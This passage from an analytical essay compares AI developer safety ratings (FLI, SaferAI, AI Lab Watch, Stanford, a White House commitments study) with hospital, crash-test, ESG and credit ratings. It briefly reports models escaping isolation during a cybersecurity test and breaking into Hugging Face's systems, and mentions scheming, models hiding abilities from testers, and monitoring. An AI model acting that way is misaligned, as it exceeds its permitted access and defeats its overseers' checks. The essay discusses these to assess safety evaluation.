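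In the July 2018 data, hip and knee complications replaced PSI-90 as the dominant measure, although these operations affect far fewer patients. A shift like this can lower a hospital's score even if the hospital improves on every measure. Suppose a hospital improves from 80 to 82 on one measure and from 40 to 45 on another. If the first measure has 95% of the weight before the change and 5% after it, the hospital's score falls from 78 to 47.

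CMS at first disputed Rush's findings, according to Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated*. Modern Healthcare's *CMS considers tossing hospital star-rating methodology* reports that a CMS official also defended the model in July 2018. But the agency withheld the July ratings, looked into the cause, and found that changes in the data had altered the loadings. For example, PSI-90 now used data from a completely new period and weighted its ten parts differently. CMS made small technical changes and published new ratings in February 2019, in which PSI-90 was dominant again and Rush got four stars.

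CMS's own tests supported Rush's complaint. If one hidden quality drives a group of measures, a factor analysis should find one factor much stronger than any other. CMS wanted the strongest factor to be more than three times as large as the second. The ratio was over 9 for the mortality group but only 2.34 for the safety group. CMS had treated hospital safety as a single trait, although the safety measures behaved more like the separate parts of an index.

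Rearranging the measures didn't solve the problem. When YNHHSC/CORE split the safety group into medical and surgical measures, PSI-90 still dominated the surgical half. When the analysts replaced PSI-90 with its ten parts, the loading for hip and knee complications rose from 0.42 to 0.98 between two releases, then fell back to 0.43.

CMS eventually abandoned the model. A panel of experts convened by the National Quality Forum supported a simple average in September 2020 (NQF (2020)), and CMS (2020) adopted one that December. Each measure a hospital reports now has equal weight within its group, so if a hospital reports only three measures in a group, each counts for a third of the group score. AHA's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* says that ratings remain volatile for hospitals that report few measures.

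Rush was right about the weights, but that doesn't prove it deserved five stars. PSI-90 had also dominated the earlier ratings that gave Rush five. The hospital later got five stars again (Rush University Medical Center, *Two Rush Hospitals Receive Five Stars for Quality*), but its care may have changed by then.

Rush could prove its case because it could rebuild the agency's calculation. An AI developer can also rebuild SaferAI's scores, since the marks and weights are public. To allow a similar check of the AI Safety Index, FLI would have to ask its experts for a mark and a weight for each indicator, and publish them.

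## Is the standard too high for any developer to meet?

No set of weights for FLI's six domains would give any developer an A overall, but a lower standard might. A rater can compare a developer with a fixed description of good practice, which is an absolute standard, or with other developers, which is a relative one. A driving test is absolute, so all candidates can pass or all can fail. A teacher who gives an A to the top tenth of the class is grading relatively, so some students get an A even if the whole class has learned little.

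FLI uses an absolute standard. If it had graded on a curve, Anthropic would have got an A for the same evidence that earned it a C+. Relative grades would be enough for a buyer who has to choose one of the nine developers, but not for a legislator who wants to know whether the industry needs regulation, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best developer is good enough.

Relative grades also stay the same when all developers get worse together. This is a real possibility, because the Future of Life Institute reports that safety frameworks allow developers to apply them less strictly if competitors don't take similar precautions. If all nine developers dropped the same safeguard, their ranking would not change, but their absolute grades should fall. The drawback of an absolute standard is that whoever sets it could choose one that no developer can meet.

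### Six Fs for existential safety

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone gets the lowest score, so the measure can't tell them apart. In FLI's Existential Safety domain, six of the nine developers got an F and none did better than a D+. An F appears to cover every average below 0.7, so two developers could differ by more than half a grade point and get the same letter. Meta and xAI both got an F, although FLI's reviewers welcomed Meta's first steps in dealing with the risks of the most advanced AI and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Meta could also do considerably more next year without raising its grade.

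This makes the domain poor at ranking the bottom six, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. A thermometer that reads no lower than 0°C can't distinguish −5°C from −30°C, but it still correctly indicates that water will freeze. FLI could show some of the differences without lowering the standard by publishing the average behind each letter.

A high grade in this domain may be out of reach for now. One of its four indicators requires a credible, detailed strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and perhaps nobody knows how to write one. FLI's reviewers criticised interpretability and alignment as main strategies and were sceptical of chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A developer has few known ways to earn a good mark from an expert who rejects all three.

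The other three indicators cover monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers. Developers can do more of all three today. If an expert weighted the four indicators equally and gave a developer an F for strategy and an A for everything else, the domain grade would be 3.0, a B. With 70% of the weight on strategy, the same marks would give 1.2, a D. So whether a developer can get a good grade depends partly on the weights, which FLI lets its experts choose. Even so, the three leaders could probably improve on their D+, D+ and D without solving the hardest problem in the field.

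### How much could developers gain by copying each other?

SaferAI's peer ceiling is an estimate of what the industry has already shown to be possible. Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark that any of the 12 companies earned on each of the 65 criteria, then combined those marks with the usual weights. An invented example with three equally weighted criteria shows the method:

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best mark |
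|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| Outside audit | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Risk tolerance | 10% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall | 28% | 20% | 17% | 50% |

In SaferAI's study, the median company scored 18%, the best scored 34%, and the peer ceiling was 51%. The median company therefore fell 82 points short of full marks and could have gained 33 of those points by copying its peers. No company has shown how to earn the other 49. The proportions differ greatly between the four dimensions:

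| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Share of the median's shortfall that copying would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% | 69% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% | 37% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 28% | 13% |

A company with a low governance score has little excuse, since most of what SaferAI asks for in this area already exists somewhere in the industry. Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic documents a role similar to executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is 0%. The others could create the role without any scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can draw on precedents from older industries for governance, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

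The 28% ceiling for risk analysis is no higher than OpenAI's own score. If both figures are right, hardly any company beat OpenAI on any criterion with much weight in that dimension. This is surprising because Meta scored 27% with a different framework. The ceiling is therefore worth recalculating from the published marks.

Low scores across all companies also don't prove that a practice is impossible. Every company scored 10% or less for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Yet Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list, as early as 2022. SaferAI doesn't credit research papers, so this work didn't raise the top score. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. A company needs no new science to write down how many deaths it would treat as unacceptable, although showing that a model stays within that limit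 is much harder.

### Can one developer combine the best practices?

The peer ceiling assumes that one company could afford to adopt every leading practice. The study by Stelling and colleagues excludes competition and regulation, which affect that cost. A promise in a framework is easy to copy, but the company then needs staff to keep it. A small company might afford an outside audit or a large monitoring team, but not both. A precaution that delays a release is also easier to adopt if competitors accept the same delay.

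The ceiling also depends on how finely the rater divides the rubric. Combining the best company's score in each of SaferAI's four dimensions gives 37.5%, whereas combining the best score on each criterion gives 51%. Combining the best domain scores in FLI's index would give at most 2.73, barely a B-, because Anthropic already leads in nearly every domain. A ceiling built from FLI's 37 indicators could be considerably higher, but FLI does not score them.

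Grading errors also raise the ceiling, because the highest of 12 marks is often one on which the grader was generous. If all 12 frameworks were equally good on a criterion and the typical error was 10 points, the highest mark would on average be about 16 points too high. SaferAI's checks for consistency between companies should reduce this bias.

The assumption is most plausible for governance. A single company can have a risk officer, an internal auditor and a board committee, as large banks do. Anthropic alone scores 49% on governance, about two-thirds of the ceiling.

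Stanford's transparency index offers a rare test of whether a company can combine what its peers do separately. Wan and colleagues report that in 2023, 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company, but no company met more than 54. In May 2024, seven months later, the top score on the same indicators was 85. One developer therefore met more indicators than all the companies assessed in 2023 had met between them. The 2024 edition let companies submit new information and covered more of them, which made a high score easier to reach. Publishing another fact is also usually easier than adding another safeguard.

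The 2025 edition produced an even higher score, IBM's 95 on a revised set of indicators. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Without IBM in the sample, those six might have looked impossible to meet.

IBM's result doesn't fully carry over to the developers of the most capable models. IBM and the two companies closest to it in the transparency index, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may value detailed documentation more than consumers do. IBM is also not in FLI's index, which concentrates on the most capable models, so it may reveal less that is useful to competitors when it describes how it trains its own. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and its transparency score was in the middle. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency.

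The comparison with IBM is strongest for disclosures that reveal no technical secrets. If IBM can explain its policies and tests, OpenAI and Google can probably do the same. The comparison is weaker for training data and computing power, where leading developers have more to hide from each other, and a company's own past is better evidence there. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, so it didn't stop because it was unable to disclose them. Because the index measures disclosure, none of this shows that IBM's precautions would be enough for a much more capable model.

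### Attainable and adequate standards

A safety standard can be correct even if no developer can meet it. If a river can rise six metres and a village can afford only a four-metre flood wall, an engineer should still report that the wall is too low, because the village will flood when the river rises that high, even if the villagers did their best. Similarly, the argument that nobody could do better defends a developer against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that the developer's practice is safe.

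Unlike the village, a developer can also choose not to build or release a model that it can't make safe. Developers can answer that holding back alone might achieve little, because a less careful competitor would release one anyway. That may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't make the released model safer, so it shouldn't raise the grade.

SaferAI borrowed its criteria from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries because their practices have managed serious risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues also expect regulators, investors and the public to want comparable assurance from AI companies. One could object that AI is too young to meet this standard, since older industries improved over decades by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a new field.

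Supporters of a demanding standard argue that AI companies may not get the chance to learn in the same way. Some harms could be irreversible, models' abilities may improve before safeguards exist, and a model might hide its abilities from testers. If they are right, the field's youth explains the low scores but also makes them more worrying.

Cohere raises a version of the same objection in its framework. It leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because studies of these dangers have limited "methodological maturity". That is a fair reason to distrust precise estimates of the risk, but a weak reason to have no plan for it.

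OpenAI accepts much of SaferAI's position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI and SaferAI therefore disagree more about how soon developers can meet such a standard than about whether it is the right one.

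### Testing a model before staff use it

One of the Future of Life Institute's demands turned out to be at least partly attainable. In July 2026 the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff started using a model widely. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose the timing of outside tests relative to internal use, and it said testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

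Earlier testing already had some precedent. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the year before, one respondent said outside tests for scheming, situational awareness and cyberattack ability came before broad internal use, while another said its outside tests came after.

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use and another before public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. These checks matter because a model in staff use can reach the internet,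 the company's Slack messages and its source code.

The review fits FLI's advice about timing, but it may not provide the independent check of outside testing, because in the Japanese account outside testers become involved before public release rather than before staff use.

The order of events doesn't show that FLI's advice caused the change. OpenAI had other strong reasons to act:

- In July its models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release in response.
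- OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites that incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability.
- Limited internal use of another model had revealed failures that earlier tests missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access to the model while it improved the tests and safeguards.

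The last case also shows that an attainable test may be inadequate, because some failures appeared only when staff gave the model real work. A cautious developer could test the model first, then allow limited use under close monitoring before giving it to all its staff.

### Crash tests that carmakers called impossible

Carmakers once made the same complaint about crash tests, but a car soon met the standard they had called unreachable. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, released its first results in February 1997. It had tested seven small cars and rated their protection of adult occupants out of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Leading manufacturers said the tests were so severe that no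 car could earn four stars. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) reports the industry's claim that cars would have to be "built like battering rams".

Five months later, Euro NCAP (1997) gave four stars to the Volvo S40, the only one of the 13 cars in its group to earn them. The Independent's *The high road to disaster* reported that another five got three stars. Five months is too short to design a new car, so most of the S40's protection must have existed when manufacturers called the standard impossible. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that more four-star cars followed and that the Renault Laguna earned five stars in 2001.

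The car safety standard was both attainable and useful. The European Commission reports that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating.

AI has no equivalent of the S40 yet. IBM's score of 95 comes closest, but it is for transparency. SaferAI's 51% is a hypothetical score that combines the best practices of 12 developers. Carmakers also knew how to strengthen a car's body, whereas nobody has shown how to control an AI system that exceeds human abilities. The car precedent therefore answers complaints about governance or testing better than it answers complaints about FLI's demand for an existential safety strategy.

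A car with a high star rating could still leave people at risk. The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* points out that Euro NCAP tested only one version of each model. The Renault Modus got five stars with curtain airbags that the cheapest version lacked.

In 2012, an American crash test showed that almost a whole industry could meet a standard that missed a serious danger. By then most new cars did well in the older frontal test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by insurers. The institute added a small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The first 11 cars tested were midsize luxury or near-luxury models, and only three got one of the top two ratings. The older test had not exposed this weakness, though the cars were no more dangerous than before. Manufacturers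 then strengthened their designs, and the institute's researchers later found that drivers of cars with the top rating were less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars with the lowest.

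## Do different raters agree about the same developers?

The small-overlap test exposed a weakness because it checked crash safety differently from the older test. A second rating can do the same for an AI safety rating. If several raters using different rubrics and different evidence all put a developer near the bottom, a flaw in one rubric can't be the whole explanation.

### What agreement can prove

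In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) ask for two kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement between separate measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs. For example, a new test of social skill should agree with other tests of social skill, and less with a vocabulary test. If it agrees equally well with both, it may only measure how good people are with words.

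To check whether scores reflect the attribute being measured or the method used to measure it, researchers measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and compare the correlations. Suppose two raters each score developers on testing and governance. Rater A's testing scores should correlate more strongly with rater B's testing scores than with either rater's governance scores. If A's testing and governance scores correlate at 0.8, but A's and B's testing scores correlate at only 0.4, the scores depend more on the rater than on the attribute.

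Agreement is also weak evidence that ratings are accurate if the raters share the same errors. Suppose 30% of the variance in each rater's scores comes from real differences in practice, 30% from distortions in documents that both raters use, and 40% from the rater's own errors. Their scores would correlate at 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. If the raters used separate documents with unrelated distortions, the correlation would be only 0.3.

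### The White House commitments study

Another rating compares companies with their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

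Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. If each had awarded points at random to half the pairs, they would have agreed about 50% of the time.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83.3% | OpenAI |
| 80.0% | Anthropic |
| 76.7% | Google |
| 73.3% | Microsoft |
| 66.7% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53.3% | IBM |
| 50.0% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
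| 43.4% | Cohere |
| 36.7% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13.3% | Apple |

Adobe's score is probably a misprint. The study's average of 53.3% works only if Adobe scored 50%.

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports.

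These scores are high partly because the standard was lenient. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a US government consortium on AI safety. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

Companies also got full marks for watermarking audio and images if they made no models that produce them. In the BLOOM-Z dispute, a developer lost points on questions that didn't apply to it, whereas these companies gained points. Without the four watermarking indicators, Palantir's score would fall from 37% to 27%.

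### Five ratings side by side

The table shows every developer that at least two of the five raters scored. The FLI scores are from Summer 2026 and the AI Lab Watch scores from July 2025. The Stanford column gives scores from the 2025 transparency index, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) summarises.

| Developer | FLI (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Stanford (out of 100) | White House study |
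|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 46 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 35 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind or Google | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 41 | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 31 | 67% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | – | 26 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | 14 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1% | 32 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 18 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 3% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | – | 18% | – | 39 | 67% |
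| NVIDIA | – | 16% | – | – | 50% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | – | – | 43% |
| IBM | – | – | – | 95 | 53% |

The raters disagree greatly about how high the scores should be. Microsoft got 73% in the White House study for publishing some evidence of keeping most of its promises, but 3% from AI Lab Watch because it had done little to prepare for catastrophic risks from more capable models. More than a fifth of the AI Lab Watch score depends on preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while working against them, and Stein-Perlman gave no company more than 8% for that. Because a low percentage can mean different things from different raters, it is fairer to compare how they rank the developers.

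Four of the ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All four put Anthropic first among these five and xAI last.

### How closely do FLI and SaferAI agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* developers without ties, where *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks,

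*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

| Developer | SaferAI | FLI, Winter 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For the Winter 2025 edition, the squared differences are 4 for Meta, 1 for DeepMind and 1 for xAI. They add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.70. For Summer 2026 they add up to 2, so the correlation is 0.90. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked the five developers in the same order as the Winter edition, so its correlation is also 0.70.

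With only five developers, small changes in scores can shift the correlation a lot. It rose from 0.70 to 0.90 only because Meta and xAI swapped places, and the Future of Life Institute had scored them 0.07 points apart in the Winter edition. If SaferAI had scored DeepMind slightly more than one percentage point higher, the Summer 2026 correlation would be 1.

Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders. If one rater had ranked them at random, the correlation would be 0.90 or higher in 5 of those orders (4%) and 0.70 or higher in 14 (12%). The Summer 2026 result is therefore unlikely to be chance, but nobody thinks the raters ranked developers at random, and ruling that out shows little about how closely they agree. For a correlation of 0.90, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.99, though it is rough for so few cases. For 0.70, the range includes zero.

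The evidence that these ratings measure different things is weaker still. FLI's Summer 2026 ranking of the five developers correlates at 0.90 with SaferAI's, but also at 0.90 with the ranking in Stanford's index, which measures disclosure. AI Lab Watch, which is about preventing catastrophe, ranks the five in exactly the same order as Stanford's index, which gives credit for reporting water use. FLI's grades for governance, which are mostly about whistleblowing, also put the five in exactly the same order as its grades for safety frameworks.

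These results could mean that careful companies are more open, or that the safety index mainly rewards disclosure. Both explanations fit equally well, and five developers are too few to tell which is right.

DeepSeek's scores provide a little evidence that FLI's safety index and Stanford's transparency index measure different things. Of the eight developers that both indexes score, DeepSeek is fourth on Stanford's and seventh on FLI's. Wan and colleagues gave it 75% on Stanford's index for information about the model itself and 0% for monitoring after release. DeepSeek's technical openness thus earned it credit for transparency but little for safety.

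### Shared sources

The ratings are less independent than their separate publishers suggest:

- FLI borrows from SaferAI for its Safety Frameworks domain and from AI Lab Watch for its Existential Safety domain.
- The Stanford centre behind the transparency index also produces two of FLI's four sets of benchmark results, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench.
- Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on Stanford's index, and two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on that index.

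If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage in a company's framework, FLI's experts might never see it either, and both raters would mark the company down. The two low marks would seem to confirm each other even though they came from the same mistake. FLI's experts can still disagree with SaferAI about the passages they do see.

The borrowed material doesn't explain why FLI and SaferAI rank the five developers similarly. Judging by FLI's published Summer 2026 grades, the five would stay in the same order if FLI dropped both domains that use this material, and the correlation with SaferAI would still be 0.90.

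A more serious problem is that all five raters depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer could get low scores from all of them because it discloses little. Testing its models or inspecting its offices would be a better check on those scores than a sixth rating based on public information.

### Why ESG ratings disagree

Investors have faced the same problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters on 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at more than 0.9.

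The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, which let them split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** raters judge the same category by different evidence. One may assess how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
- **Scope (38%):** one rater includes a category, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
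- **Weight (6%):** raters differ over how much a category should count.

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company affects its scores in individual categories. If a rater scored a company highly in one category, it tended to score that company higher in other categories than other raters' scores would predict. One possible reason is that raters often assign analysts to companies rather than to categories, so an analyst's general impression of a company affects all its scores.

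AI raters could reduce this effect by having each grader mark one indicator for every developer. SaferAI partly does this, since one researcher gave the first scores for governance and another gave them for the other three dimensions. At FLI, the same expert may grade a company in several domains.

### Why does SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

SaferAI rates Meta at 21% and DeepMind at 20%, but Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. They say the ratings measure different aspects of safety and complement rather than contradict each other. Meta's framework makes clearer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, but other raters also count safety research and reports on individual models.

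AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree about DeepMind and Meta mostly because they cover different things. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch scored DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, and about 70% of that gap came from two categories. For assessing risks, DeepMind scored 29%, mainly for testing its models, and Meta scored 1%. For supporting safety research, DeepMind scored 56% and Meta scored 28%. SaferAI leaves out both the tests and the research.

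Scope can't explain the disagreement with FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, because the experts there judge the same kind of document by SaferAI's own set of indicators. They gave both companies a D+ in Summer 2025, but rated DeepMind higher in Winter 2025 (C+ to D+) and Summer 2026 (C to C-). The raters may have read different versions of the frameworks, since both companies have revised theirs. If they read the same versions, the disagreement must come from weight or measurement.

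Different weights could reverse the order. On SaferAI's marks, Meta leads DeepMind in three dimensions:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |

DeepMind would come first if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total, instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally. FLI's experts choose their own weights and may well care most about safeguards. But no weighting could put DeepMind more than 7 percentage points ahead, which seems too little to explain the full-grade gap between a C+ and a D+.

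Differences in what the raters measure probably explain much of the rest. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. In Winter 2025, FLI praised Meta for having the only thresholds based on outcomes but said the trigger for acting on them was too high. SaferAI could therefore have given Meta credit for stating a clear threshold, while FLI's experts marked it down for setting the trigger too high.

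The experts may also have judged DeepMind's framework more kindly because they knew about the company's testing and research. Without marks for each indicator, outsiders can't measure how much each cause contributed.

Both ratings of Meta could be right. A regulator who wants to know how firm Meta's written commitments are should give more weight to SaferAI's score, but AI Lab Watch and FLI's Risk Assessment domain, where Meta got a D+, will tell a buyer more about how thoroughly Meta tests its models.

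### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The European Union has responded to disagreement among ESG raters with Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters must publish their methods and data sources, and if they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, they must disclose the weight of each. Raters based in the EU now need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, and those based elsewhere need another form of approval to operate in the EU. Raters also can't sell consulting services from the same legal entity, because they might favour their own clients.

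The regulation doesn't specify what raters should measure or how, so they can continue to disagree, but investors should find it easier to see why.

Similar rules would affect the AI raters differently. SaferAI already publishes its weights, but it also helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked that framework third of 12. Even if the help was unpaid and the score was fair, a rating from an organisation that had not helped write the framework would have been more convincing. FLI would have to disclose little more about its overall score, since its six domains count equally. But in the ESG study, differences in weights caused far less of the disagreement than differences in measurement. To show why they disagree about a developer, FLI and SaferAI would need to publish their marks on the same indicators for the same version of that developer's framework.

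## Do ratings predict what goes wrong?

Several raters can agree about a developer and all be wrong, so a stronger test is to compare their grades with what happens afterwards. This requires a criterion, meaning an outcome outside the rating to check the grades against. Credit-rating agencies have a fairly clear one, because a borrower either repays its debts or defaults, but AI safety raters have not settled on one.

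### How credit agencies check their grades

Agencies such as Standard & Poor's, now part of S&P Global, grade borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to C. Investment grade covers BBB- and above, and speculative grade covers everything below. S&P records each company's grade at the start of the year and then counts the defaults at each grade. These figures come from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025):

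| Grade | Average one-year default rate, 1981–2024 | Highest rate in any year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 49.46% |

The average default rate rises with each step down from AAA. Of the 145 companies that defaulted in 2024, 130 had a rating at the start of the year, and 129 of those were rated speculative grade. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) reports that no investment-grade company defaulted in 2025.

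S&P also publishes a Gini ratio, which measures how well its grades rank companies by risk. One way to calculate it is to pair every company that defaulted with every company that didn't. The ratio is the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the lower grade, minus the share in which it had the higher grade. Suppose eight of 20 companies with a low grade default, as do two of 80 with a high grade. That makes 900 pairs. The defaulter has the lower grade in 624 and the higher grade in 24, and the rest are ties, so the ratio is 600/900, or 67%. It would be 100% for perfect grades and about zero for random ones.

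S&P's ratio was 89.4% in 2024, and its long-run average is 82.9%. The average falls to 69.2% for defaults within seven years, so the grades are less informative over longer periods.

S&P's credit grades rank companies by risk better than they show how risky each one is. Only 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009, after the financial crisis. The level of risk is even harder to judge from AI ratings. FLI grades against an absolute standard, but its grades don't predict a particular accident rate, so nobody can check whether they are too high or too low in the way that S&P's readers can check the default rate for a B.

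S&P is evaluating its own ratings here, and it has some discretion over what counts as a default. Nearly 60% of the defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades lenders to accept much less than it promised them. But a missed payment is hard to hide, and other agencies find a similar pattern. KBRA (2026), a smaller one, reports that its investment-grade borrowers defaulted much less often than its other borrowers.

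### Why top-rated mortgage securities failed

The agencies' good record with companies didn't carry over to mortgage securities. To make one, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into layers, and the bottom layers take the first losses. An agency may therefore give the top layer a AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

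One cause was that the agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Suppose a security loses money only if three loans all fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1% (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10). If all three borrowers depend on rising house prices, so that their loans fail together, the chance is 10%. The agencies had little data on nationwide falls in house prices, and the one that began in 2006 hit borrowers all over the country.

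The agencies also departed from their own models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. They found that a leading agency often made the AAA layer larger than its main model justified. The securities with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

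The companies that issued these securities paid for the ratings and could use another agency, which gave agencies a reason to be generous. Older evidence suggests that this arrangement raises grades. S&P charged investors until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower than Moody's before the change and no different after it. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P had more to gain from generosity, such as those that would bring larger fees. AI companies will hire their own outside auditors under the White House accord, so the auditors could face the same temptation.

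The mortgage ratings' failure looks much worse when measured by downgrades, which record the agency revising its opinion, than by the money investors lost. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) followed mortgage securities issued up to 2008 and found that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013, a bad result for a grade meant to indicate almost no risk. The study did not cover collateralised debt obligations, many of which lost far more.

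### The US Treasury's $2 trillion complaint

In August 2011 S&P told the US Treasury that it was about to lower the country's credit rating from AAA to AA+. Treasury officials checked the draft and found that S&P's projection of government debt in ten years was about $2 trillion too high, because it had combined official budget figures with the wrong assumption about spending growth. S&P corrected the number and announced the downgrade the same evening.

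The Treasury complained that S&P had dropped part of its economic argument and kept the conclusion. S&P replied that its grades mostly reflected the next three to five years. Correcting the error lowered its forecast of net debt in 2015 only from 81% to 79% of GDP, although the forecast for 2021 fell from 93% to 85%. S&P also cited politicians' unwillingness to deal with the debt, a reason the error didn't affect.

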